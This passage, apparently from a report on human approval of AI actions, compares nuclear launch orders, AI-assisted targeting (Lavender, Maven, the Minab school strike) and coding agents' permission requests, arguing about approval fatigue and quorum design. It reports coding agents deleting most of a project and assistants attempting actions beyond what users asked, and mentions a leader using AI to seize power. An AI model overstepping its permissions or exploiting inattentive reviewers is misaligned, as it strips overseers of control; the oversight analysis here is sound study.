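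Hering's question touched on both the president's sanity and the order's lawfulness, which are separate matters because even a sane president can give an unlawful order. A launch officer underground can't investigate either in a few minutes, but the Air Force could still have told Hering who was responsible for checking before the message reached him. Kehler gave roughly that answer in 2017, when he wrote that crews must have complete confidence that others have enforced the law at every stage, from choosing the targets to the president's command.

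### "I am not ready to proceed"

Kehler told the senators that an order must come from someone with the authority to give it and must comply with the law of armed conflict. That law requires military necessity, distinction between military targets and civilians, and proportionality, meaning that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. He said he would have refused a president's order if he had judged it illegal.

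Senator Ron Johnson asked Kehler what he would do about an order that nobody had properly examined. Kehler did not think the lack of proper examination would automatically make the order illegal, but he said he would have told his superiors that he had a question and "I am not ready to proceed." When Johnson asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

Asked a similar question, McKeon said the president would probably tell the defense secretary to order the commander to go ahead. If the commander still resisted, he said, the president would need a new secretary or a new commander, and the country would have a constitutional crisis. A refusal at this level could delay a launch, but the president might find someone more willing.

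General John Hyten, who held Kehler's old post in 2017, addressed the same question at a security forum in Halifax, Canada, four days after the hearing. He said that if an order was illegal, he would tell the president so, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. That seems plausible when the president wants a lawful way to achieve something, but it is less reassuring if he has already decided what to do.

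Lawyers can give advice at three points before the crews receive their message. They help prepare the standard plans, they review plans that officers write during a crisis, though faster, and they advise the people on the conference call. Kehler said he always had a legal adviser at his side and asked for advice if he was not getting it.

Lawyers still have no vote on a launch order. Knight-Boyle observes that, in practice, the order has to satisfy only the officers in the chain of command, who are not lawyers. Lawyers who approve a plan in advance also cannot know whether it would be lawful when carried out, because that depends on the circumstances at the time. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing seven million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans, but that someone would have to demonstrate to the lawyer that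 it would really save them.

### What the law expects of a subordinate

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Disobeying a lawful order in peacetime can bring a dishonourable discharge and up to five years of confinement, and in wartime the maximum penalty is death. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, told the Senate committee that the military presumes an order to be legal if it comes through the chain of command from someone with authority.

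The Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for American military trials, contains a similar presumption but makes an exception for patently illegal orders, such as an order to commit a crime. At the hearing, Senator Marco Rubio gave the example of an order to enter a village full of civilians and kill everybody. Under the manual, someone who carries out an unlawful order has a defence unless he knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

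Most difficult orders are less obvious than Rubio's. Senator Todd Young asked how certain an officer has to be that a strike is disproportionate. McKeon knew of no strict standard, and Kehler could not describe one from memory. In doubtful cases, a subordinate takes a serious personal risk by refusing and usually has a defence for obeying.

For launch crews, nearly every order falls into the doubtful category, because 150 characters of code can't look patently illegal. Crews still have a duty to refuse, but they have no information that would trigger it. Civilian officials approving an AI's action would be subject to other laws, but could face a similar incentive not to ask questions. If the harbour briefing never mentions the vote count, an official who signs without asking about it can later claim that nothing looked wrong, while one who asks loses that excuse.

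### The dispute over Senator Kelly's video

In November 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democrats in Congress posted a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. All six had military or intelligence backgrounds. They did not identify any illegal order, but at the time some military officials and allied governments were questioning the legality of American strikes on suspected drug traffickers at sea (Cole, 2026, *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly*).

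President Trump accused the lawmakers of sedition. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that encouraging troops to ignore their commanders undermined discipline and created "doubt and confusion" that endangered them, according to a post quoted in Comic Sands' *Mark Kelly Speaks Out In Blistering Video*. In January, Hegseth censured Kelly and moved to reduce his retired rank, which would also have cut his pay. Prosecutors tried to indict the lawmakers, but a grand jury declined.

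On 12 February Judge Richard Leon blocked the punishment while Kelly's lawsuit continued. He found that the Pentagon had violated Kelly's right to free speech, according to Military Times' *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Kelly’s punishment for unlawful orders video* (2026). The government appealed. At the hearing on 7 May, its lawyer conceded that Kelly had never used the words "disobey lawful orders". Judge Nina Pillard pointed out that the Naval Academy teaches every student the duty to disobey unlawful orders. The lawyer replied that Kelly had been trying to influence serving troops, and that Hegseth had inferred from a pattern of public statements that Kelly intended to counsel disobedience, Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said 'disobey lawful orders'* reports. Cole thought two of the three judges seemed ready to reject the government's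 case and the third had some sympathy for it.

The court heard arguments about what Kelly meant and what the Pentagon may punish a retired officer for saying, so its ruling will not establish which orders a serving officer should refuse. In an approval system, Kelly's concern about unlawful orders and Hegseth's concern about confusion are both reasons to settle beforehand who decides whether an order is lawful.

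### Should signers check only authenticity?

Speed is the most familiar argument for having signers check only that an order is authentic. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, told Ideastream Public Media (2017) that the American system is designed to react very quickly and to bypass almost everyone. Feaver describes an "always-never" dilemma. The weapons must always be available for a legitimate order, or they will not deter an attack, but they must never be used by accident or without permission. A legal debate among launch crews could weaken deterrence by making retaliation less certain.

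Speed matters much less when the president starts the process himself. Feaver distinguishes between the military waking the president to report an attack and the president waking the military to order one. In the second case, he expects that many people would have to cooperate and their questions would slow the process. The harbour order is closer to this case. An hour's delay might help the armed group and could cost lives, but it would not destroy the government's ability to respond.

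A second argument is that voters chose the president, not the officers. Rubio warned the committee about "bunker lawyers" throughout the chain of command who might disobey any order they disagreed with. But elections don't entitle a president to break the law, and an officer who refuses to massacre a village is not making policy. A standard such as proportionality is harder to apply. Weaver's example depends on a military forecast, so an officer who thinks the strike would fail could present a disagreement about strategy as a legal objection.

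The most convincing reason for launch crews to check only that an order is authentic is that they have too little information to judge whether it is lawful. Without any facts they would have to guess, and some guesses would block lawful orders. But officials approving an AI's action have time to read evidence and talk to people, so an approval system can give them information that a crew with two minutes could not use.

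The main counterargument is that an authenticity check can stop an impostor but not the person entitled to give the order. Forethought proposed several signers because a head of state might use AI to seize power, and that leader's commands for a coup would be authentic.

Defenders of the nuclear system can reply that senior officers with legal advisers examine an order before the crews see it. A crew can then reasonably trust the chain of command, provided the senior officers do their job. The harbour officials have no such chain. They sign last, and the order then goes to a program that counts signatures. If they leave the legal question to somebody else, they need to know who is responsible for it.

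### What the harbour officials would need

Suppose the country's emergency law allows the president to cut communications only to prevent an imminent attack, and only if nothing milder would work. The request should quote both conditions and give the facts that are supposed to satisfy each. An official could then object that the intercepts show no attack before next week, or that blocking a few phones would be enough, which is easier than telling the president that the whole order feels wrong.

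The officials also need some facts that did not come from the AI, because otherwise they could apply the law correctly to a false account of events. The defence minister could ask intelligence officers for the original intercepts, and the justice minister could ask the electoral commission whether it was counting votes.

Each official should be able to consult a lawyer, as Kehler did. At least one of those lawyers should not work for the president, so that the five officials do not all rely on a single opinion from his legal office. The lawyers should also have time to check any AI-written justification against the law itself.

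An hour may be too short for legal review. But if urgent requests could skip it, the president would be tempted to call every request urgent. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman's proposal for nuclear launches has a similar weakness. It would require two cabinet members to certify an order, except under enemy attack, and Knight-Boyle objects that somebody would have to decide what counts as an attack. The harbour rules could limit the damage by letting an urgent approval last only 30 minutes and cover only a few mobile masts, while the full shutdown would still need legal review first.

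The screen could offer Kehler's reply, "not ready to proceed", as a third choice alongside approving and refusing. An official who chose it would have to write a question, and would not count as approving until satisfied with the answer. Many people would find it easier to ask a president a question than to refuse him, and the question could reveal a fact that the other officials had missed.

McKeon's account of a president replacing one commander with another suggests that a president could get around any panel by replacing the officials who refuse. Replacing an official would void the existing signatures, as with the standing permission, but the president could still collect new ones from a friendlier panel. The rules could therefore bar a replacement from signing any order that was already pending. Officials who refuse also need protection. A law could prevent the government from dismissing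 or demoting them for a refusal made in good faith and with written reasons, even if a court later found the order lawful. Without the requirement for reasons, the law would also protect officials who refused because they disliked the president.

### Giving one signer the legal question

Betts and Waxman propose that the defense secretary certify that a launch order really came from the president, and that the attorney general certify that it is legal. A bill from Representative Scott Peters would instead make the defense secretary certify both for any nuclear first strike. Knight-Boyle objects that such certificates would in practice give unelected officials a veto over the president, which raises constitutional problems. She also doubts that a defense secretary appointed by the president would be much of a check, and worries about what would happen if the secretary could not be reached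 in a crisis.

The constitutional objection concerns the American president's power as commander-in-chief. A government designing rules for its own AI could write the veto into law from the start, though it might face similar objections if the AI controlled weapons.

Requiring a separate legal signature could make the harbour quorum much less likely to approve an unlawful order. Suppose the justice minister, who knows the law, has a 20 per cent chance of approving such an order, and each of the other four signers has an 80 per cent chance. If they decide independently, a rule requiring any three of the five signatures lets the order through 85 per cent of the time, because the other four can approve it without her. If one of the three signatures must be hers, the order passes only 19 per cent of the time.

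Requiring the minister's signature can never help a bad order go through, since every order that passes the second rule would also have passed the first. But it can block good orders. If the minister is unreachable or wrongly objects one time in ten, about one lawful order in ten fails. A deputy could sign when the minister is absent, but the president may have appointed both of them. A judge on call would be more independent, though relying on judges who hear only the government's side has its own problems.

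The other officials may stop thinking about the law once it is somebody else's job. That matters little in this example, because they were catching few legal problems anyway. If they caught none, the unlawful order would pass 20 per cent of the time instead of 19. It would matter more if the minister were loyal to the president or had misread the law, so the others should still refuse anything obviously illegal.

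They can also take on questions they are better able to answer. Software can verify the president's signature, and one official can phone him to check that nobody has stolen his key. The defence minister could say whether the evidence shows an imminent attack, the head of the emergency services could say whether ambulances would keep their radio band, and the telecoms regulator could say what else runs through the two exchanges.

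The justice minister needs those answers because she can't judge whether a shutdown is proportionate without knowing whom it would harm. She should decide after the others have reported what they found, but without seeing whether they approved. If her conclusion depends on a fact, such as the vote count having ended, she can make that fact a condition of her signature. The program should then withhold the order until someone at the electoral commission confirms that the count has ended.

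## Military targeting: officers approving targets proposed by software

Unlike launch crews, who get an order and almost no information about it, officers who approve air strikes are supposed to have intelligence on each target, and are expected to weigh it under the law of war. In the American military, and reportedly in the Israeli one, software now gathers much of that intelligence and suggests what to strike. An officer can then approve a target because the software proposed it, without asking why.

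### Lavender, as six officers described it

The best-known account of such approvals is *‘Lavender’*, which the Israeli magazine +972 published with its sister publication Local Call in April 2024. It relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They described software called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it gave high ratings to people whose data resembled theirs. Anyone rated above a threshold became a potential target. Four of the officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

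About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people the software had marked and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The officers said the army then let them act on the software's ratings without examining the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women. A senior officer called B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, that hearing a voice was enough to tell whether it was a man's, and that he had "zero added value as a human". A strike still required an estimate of how many civilians it would kill.

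The check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake. But B. said most mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, who would pass the check. A second officer doing the same check would have heard the same male voice and approved the same wrong person.

At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would have taken about 230 people a month of full-time work. A large army could probably have found that many people, so the short check reflected a staffing choice as well as a shortage of time. One officer defended that choice by saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower. B. said that he trusted the statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Even if he was right about the soldier, somebody still has to catch the errors that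 an accurate system makes, so his argument supports finding a calmer reviewer.

The 90 per cent figure also applied only to the list the staff had sampled. B. said that the army lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, and that under broader definitions the software began marking police officers and civil defence workers. Suppose 90 per cent of the people on a first list of 10,000 are militants, and a lower threshold adds another 10,000 people, of whom 60 per cent are militants. Militants then make up 75 per cent of the combined list, but an officer who knows only about the original sample will still believe the figure is 90 per cent.

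### The Israeli military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also said that what the newspaper called a system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army had cleared for attack. Under IDF directives, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. Commanders must then weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians.

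| Claim | Who makes it | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers | No such kill list exists |
| Review took about 20 seconds | One unnamed officer | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Officers checked only that the target was male | Unnamed officers | Analysts must verify that the target is lawful |
| About 10 per cent of those marked were wrong | Unnamed officers, citing an internal sample | No figure given |
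| The army allowed a fixed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two unnamed officers | Commanders assess each strike individually |

The accounts could conflict partly because the IDF statement mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they say they did. Both could be accurate if officers ignored the directives in the first weeks of the war, or if their superiors counted a 20-second check as an independent examination.

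The denial that the army uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military AI centre. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, he described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and chose a threshold, and that the army had used the software in May 2021. He insisted that humans made the final decisions. The lecture supports the officers' description of the technology, but he did not name Lavender or describe how anybody reviewed targets in Gaza.

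Outside sources confirm little more. An IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about targets (UPI, 2024), so the database is not in dispute. +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024), so the newspaper's report is not a second investigation of the same facts. Human Rights Watch (2024) used some data that the military had put online, apparently by mistake, but also drew on press reports. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

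The officers also disagree about how long the practice lasted. According to the article, approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, but one officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. If E. is right, the army may have relied on the 20-second check for a much shorter time than the other accounts suggest. The 20-second figure comes from one man's memory of his own work, which is good evidence that such reviews happened but not of how common they were.

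### How long Americans spend on a target

The American military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence and suggests targets. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before developers added language models and about 5,000 afterwards, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Manson describes an army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. Her example is a single soldier, and she does not say how many of those targets the army struck.

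During the war with Iran that began in February 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that humans kept the final say over what to attack and when, but American officials have not said how long each review takes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, put the pace after three weeks at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). That is one every three to five minutes, but many teams work at once, so reviewers may have spent much longer on each target.

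In an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in 2026 one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. Assuming ordinary working hours in the earlier war and twelve-hour days in 2026, the time per target fell from between 50 and 100 hours to about five minutes. Sankar was promoting his product, and planning covers more than review. Still, if he is even roughly right, people have lost most of the time in which they might have noticed a mistake.

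### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, around 120 of them children. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late September, but unnamed officials described the findings to Bloomberg, whose report other outlets summarised.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2017 satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound, and by 2018 they showed a football pitch and children's play markings. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The database still listed the site as military.

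Some staff at the command that carried out the Minab school strike relied on Maven to flag old or conflicting intelligence, but it did not. Officials did not claim the software had malfunctioned, and Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* recounts that work on target lists took minutes rather than the hours it used to take. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut the size of its civilian-harm teams, and none of their members reviewed the site.

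A second officer reading the same database entry would have seen the same military site. Anyone who opened a recent satellite image would have had a good chance of seeing the school, even without special skill or secret intelligence. As in Citibank's reconciliation, the useful check was a comparison with a different source. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These may help, but the next reviewer could also assume that the software has already done the checking.

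Congress still lacks basic facts about such reviews. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September hearing warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still proposing questions in *Questions for Congress* for lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians.

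### Patriot and Aegis

Older weapons provide better-documented examples of how people come to trust targeting software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both have settings that control how much the software does.

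| Patriot mode | What the software does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Detects and tracks | Nobody fires |
| Automatic identification | Also labels each track as friend, unknown or hostile | Nobody fires |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Also ranks the threats | Nobody fires |
| Automatic engagement | Also launches missiles | Patriot fires |

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, because a ballistic missile leaves crews very little time to decide. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. In the other two, Patriot misidentified coalition aircraft, and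 three people died.

In some of these incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track. Switching to this mode had given the operator a decision to make, but training had not prepared operators to question the system's identifications. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found fault with Patriot's displays, software and operating rules.

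The Navy prefers its sailors to decide. Several qualified people help identify a contact, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may not be working properly.

The Patriot crews trusted a system that was wrong. In 1988, however, the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, misread correct information from the system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

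The comparison supports the claim that training and default settings change how people use similar machines. It is weaker evidence about which policy is safer, because the accidents happened fifteen years apart in different kinds of fighting. The manual that Kahn and colleagues quote also appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it is not evidence of how that crew had learned to treat Aegis. The Vincennes incident is the more worrying case for a quorum, because the Navy's procedure already involved several people, and under stress they acted on a false report while the correct information was available on their own ship.

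### Why refusing costs more than approving

An officer has a legal duty to refuse a plainly unlawful strike, but most doubtful targets are merely uncertain, and the consequences for the officer are lopsided. Suppose he thinks there is a chance w that a target is wrong. Approving a wrong target costs him A if somebody finds out, which happens with probability d. Refusing a correct target costs him R, and his superiors always notice. Looking only at his own interests, he should refuse when

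w × d × A > (1 − w) × R.

If w is 10 per cent and every mistake comes to light, the officer refuses only if A is more than nine times R. If only one mistake in ten comes to light, A has to be more than 90 times R.

B. said superiors shouted at the officers to bring more targets, and another source said the army treated mistakes statistically. A shortage of targets was visible the same day, but an officer might never learn that he had approved the wrong man. None of these sources described a formal quota, but the pressure had a similar effect. One officer said he added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

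Rank makes it even harder to disagree. Once the army told officers to treat Lavender's ratings almost as orders, an officer who wanted to examine the intelligence was questioning his commanders' decision as well as the software's rating. He would also have slowed everyone waiting for his approval.

Air defence crews have good reason to fear a missed target more than a wrong one, because a missile that Patriot ignores may kill them within minutes. The Navy's 1991 manual tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and it does not identify itself correctly. The same fear can affect an attacking force. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander was protecting troops 300 metres away, which gave him a reason to act quickly even on weak evidence, and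 he called in a strike. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the strike killed two farm workers and maimed a third. The American military rejected the survivor's claim.

That reasoning does not apply to a building or to a junior militant asleep at home. The school at Minab could not move, and the hurry came from an order for an overwhelming first day. One of the Israeli officers said that when a strike fell through, he moved on because another 36,000 targets were waiting. If so, the army would have lost very little by setting aside a doubtful name for a day. The officials who set the pace are therefore partly responsible for what the reviewers miss.

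### Control at the design stage

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that approval at the last moment is least reliable in combat, where people have little time and no more information than the machine. His example is a white van that may be carrying explosives or a family. If a soldier can recognise a threat from the van's movements and timing, engineers can put those cues into a model. If the situation is too unusual for a model, he sees no reason to expect a frightened soldier to do better.

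Santoro also points out that no system can avoid both missed threats and wrongful attacks. He wants commanders to choose the balance between the two in advance, in line with the law and the rules of engagement, so that it does not depend on how nervous each operator is. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong. Designers, buyers and commanders would be accountable, with different penalties for honest mistakes and negligence.

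Much of this is persuasive. An officer who spends 20 seconds listening for a male voice adds almost nothing, and a stricter threshold would probably protect more people than a second officer doing the same. B. also describes an advance limit that worked. After the first week, he said, the army cut the number of civilians it would accept killing from 15 to five per junior militant, which made attacks "really difficult" because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family at home.

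He said the army later raised the number again. By his account, the army had exercised control in advance when it sampled Lavender's output, accepted a 10 per cent error rate and told officers to proceed. Moving control to the design stage gives more power to the people who choose the thresholds. If they are reckless, or are the leaders a quorum is supposed to restrain, the officers who see individual cases may be the only people who can object.

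In Minab, a database listed a school as a military site, and somebody had to look at that particular building to catch the error. No trade-off between missed threats and wrongful attacks would have corrected the entry, and an operator watching for unusual patterns would have been unlikely to notice it among 1,000 targets. The law also requires officers to examine each target, because whether a strike is proportionate depends on who is there at the time. The IDF itself says that its commanders judge each strike individually.

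An operator can often wait for another drone pass or telephone somebody who knows the area, though Santoro's white van example assumes that he must decide immediately with the information he has. A person is most useful when he can obtain a fact that the software lacks. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* accepts that the current model of oversight cannot work when targeting happens at machine speed, but argues that it should be redesigned and that governments should agree now which judgments people must continue to make. That is a better response than Santoro's for planned strikes, where commanders can usually slow down. His argument is strongest for defence against incoming missiles.

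The harbour order is closer to a planned strike. The officials could set some limits in advance, such as a ban on cutting off any site whose record nobody has verified in the past month. Before signing, they could also send engineers to the two exchanges to see who is using them. The engineers would discover the vote count even if every database still listed the building as empty.

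## Coding agents: approval requests too frequent to read

A soldier who clicks "accept" on one target after another leaves few records that outsiders can study. Software developers approve requests from coding agents in a similar way every day, and the companies that make their tools count these approvals.

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software on a user's computer. The user gives it a task, such as fixing a fault in a payments program. The agent then reads files, edits them and runs commands, and one task can take hundreds of these steps. Before a step that could do damage, the software around the agent can show the user the command and wait for an answer. The user can usually approve, refuse, or approve and turn off future requests for commands of that kind.

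Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked every user for approval by default before it ran commands or modified files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. The company says that answering so many requests leads to approval fatigue, "where people stop paying close attention to what they're approving."

### What 93 per cent can show

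A careful reader would also approve 93 per cent of requests if 93 per cent of them were harmless. Let b be the share of requests that are bad, g the share of good requests that a user approves, and u the unsafe approval rate. The overall approval rate is then

(1 − b)g + bu.

When bad requests are rare, you can tell almost nothing from the approval rate about whether anyone is catching them. Suppose one request in a thousand is bad and a user approves 93 per cent of the good ones. The overall approval rate is 92.9 per cent if the user rejects every bad request and 93.0 per cent if the user approves them all.

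By August 2026 the figure had risen to 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before starting work, and the company infers from this contrast that many people approve commands by reflex. That may be right, but people also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. A developer can reject a safe plan because she prefers another design, and she will seldom have a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder.

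The unsafe approval rate itself would be better evidence, as would the time people spend on each request or a decline in refusals as a session goes on.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic has measured the unsafe approval rate. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a practice environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 refused the command, so the unsafe approval rate was 86 per cent.

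Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, although people who get through 50 requests in a session may have been reading less carefully from the start. Even early in a session, about 83 per cent of testers approved the command, so fatigue accounts for only a small part of the failure to refuse it.

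The testers had none of their own work at risk, and a developer whose database was in danger would probably read the requests more carefully. Anthropic also published these results to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to make the requests look ineffective. Still, the result is so lopsided that it would have to be very wrong for manual approval to look like a strong safeguard.

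People did better in an experiment with plainer requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. A group of 34 who had to approve or refuse every action let through 94 per cent of the necessary actions but only 40 per cent of the excessive ones, so they were telling the two apart.

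This group spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. That is enough time to read a one-sentence request to buy a $25 lounge pass, but not to work out what a long command will do. The excessive actions were also fairly mild. Most people allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Without that action, the unsafe approval rate falls to 32 per cent.

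More than a third of the requests in Yan's simulation were excessive, while Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so Anthropic's test is probably the better guide to everyday use.

### Changes over months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a slower decline. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, while writing 22 per cent fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months.

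The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved. If it did, reviewers could have been right to approve more and comment less. Even at the end, they approved fewer than half of the submissions. They were also reviewing finished code, often hours after it arrived, whereas a permission request interrupts someone who is waiting for the agent to continue. The study gives some support to the idea that familiarity makes people less thorough, but it doesn't show how much of the change was a mistake.

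### "Always allow"

Many users deal with the requests by turning them off, and experienced users do so more often. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki.

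Anthropic interprets these numbers as a gradual build-up of trust, but cautions that some users may simply be changing a default they never liked (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reproduced by The Greek Courier, 2026). Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. So they seem to be switching to a different kind of supervision, in which they watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. This can catch an agent that is drifting off its task, but it can't stop a command that deletes the only copy of something in a second.

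By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval request, and Anthropic says many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

An "always allow" setting has the same problems of scope and expiry as the signatures at Drift. People often turn it on to finish one job. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who turned off delete protection so that an agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

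Some tools offer to create such a rule after a user has approved similar requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. For example, a system that learned from the approvals of Anthropic's testers would wrongly infer that they wanted dangerous commands to run.

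Developers who are careful in other ways still seem to approve agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action this way. So did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, which was not significantly lower than among the rest. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 per cent against 43 per cent), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for agent use. People working on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny for six of the seven types of action.

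The survey relied on people's accounts of their own habits, and the researchers discarded 380 of the 583 responses, mostly because respondents had rushed. The results still count against warnings and awareness campaigns as a remedy. One habit associated with closer review was inspecting the exact lines an agent had changed, which at least gives reviewers something concrete to look at.

### 290 reports of damaged files

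Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of them, someone suffered actual harm, such as a wiped drive or lost personal documents. The others demonstrated an attack or described a weakness.

User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the user could not tell from the request what the command would do. The two groups overlap slightly. The AI model's mistakes were a factor in 168 reports, and failures of the surrounding software in 218.

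Reports like these are useful for showing how approval fails, but not how often, because users don't report the bad commands they refused. In the 80 cases of automatic approval, nobody read a request, so clearer wording would have helped only if it had persuaded users to leave the requests switched on. In the other 31, the user saw a command whose effects were hidden, much as Bybit's signers saw code on their hardware wallets. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the two problems are connected, because people who receive hundreds of requests they can't interpret have little reason to leave them on.

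### How much can one person read?

Suppose an AI that helps run a ministry makes 400 requests a day, and each takes 90 seconds to read and consider. An official would need ten hours a day to review them all. If three officials must approve every request, each still needs ten hours, and the ministry needs 30. Adding signers increases the total reading time without giving anyone more time for each request. Officials would presumably spend eight seconds on each request, as Yan's participants did, and finish in 53 minutes.

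Adding officials does help if they divide the requests. With 15 trained officials and three assigned to each request, each official reads 80 requests a day, which takes two hours.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a model in which each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention. A program gives every action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a person. The chance that this person catches a bad action depends on ℓ, the number of requests the person has already handled:

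r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

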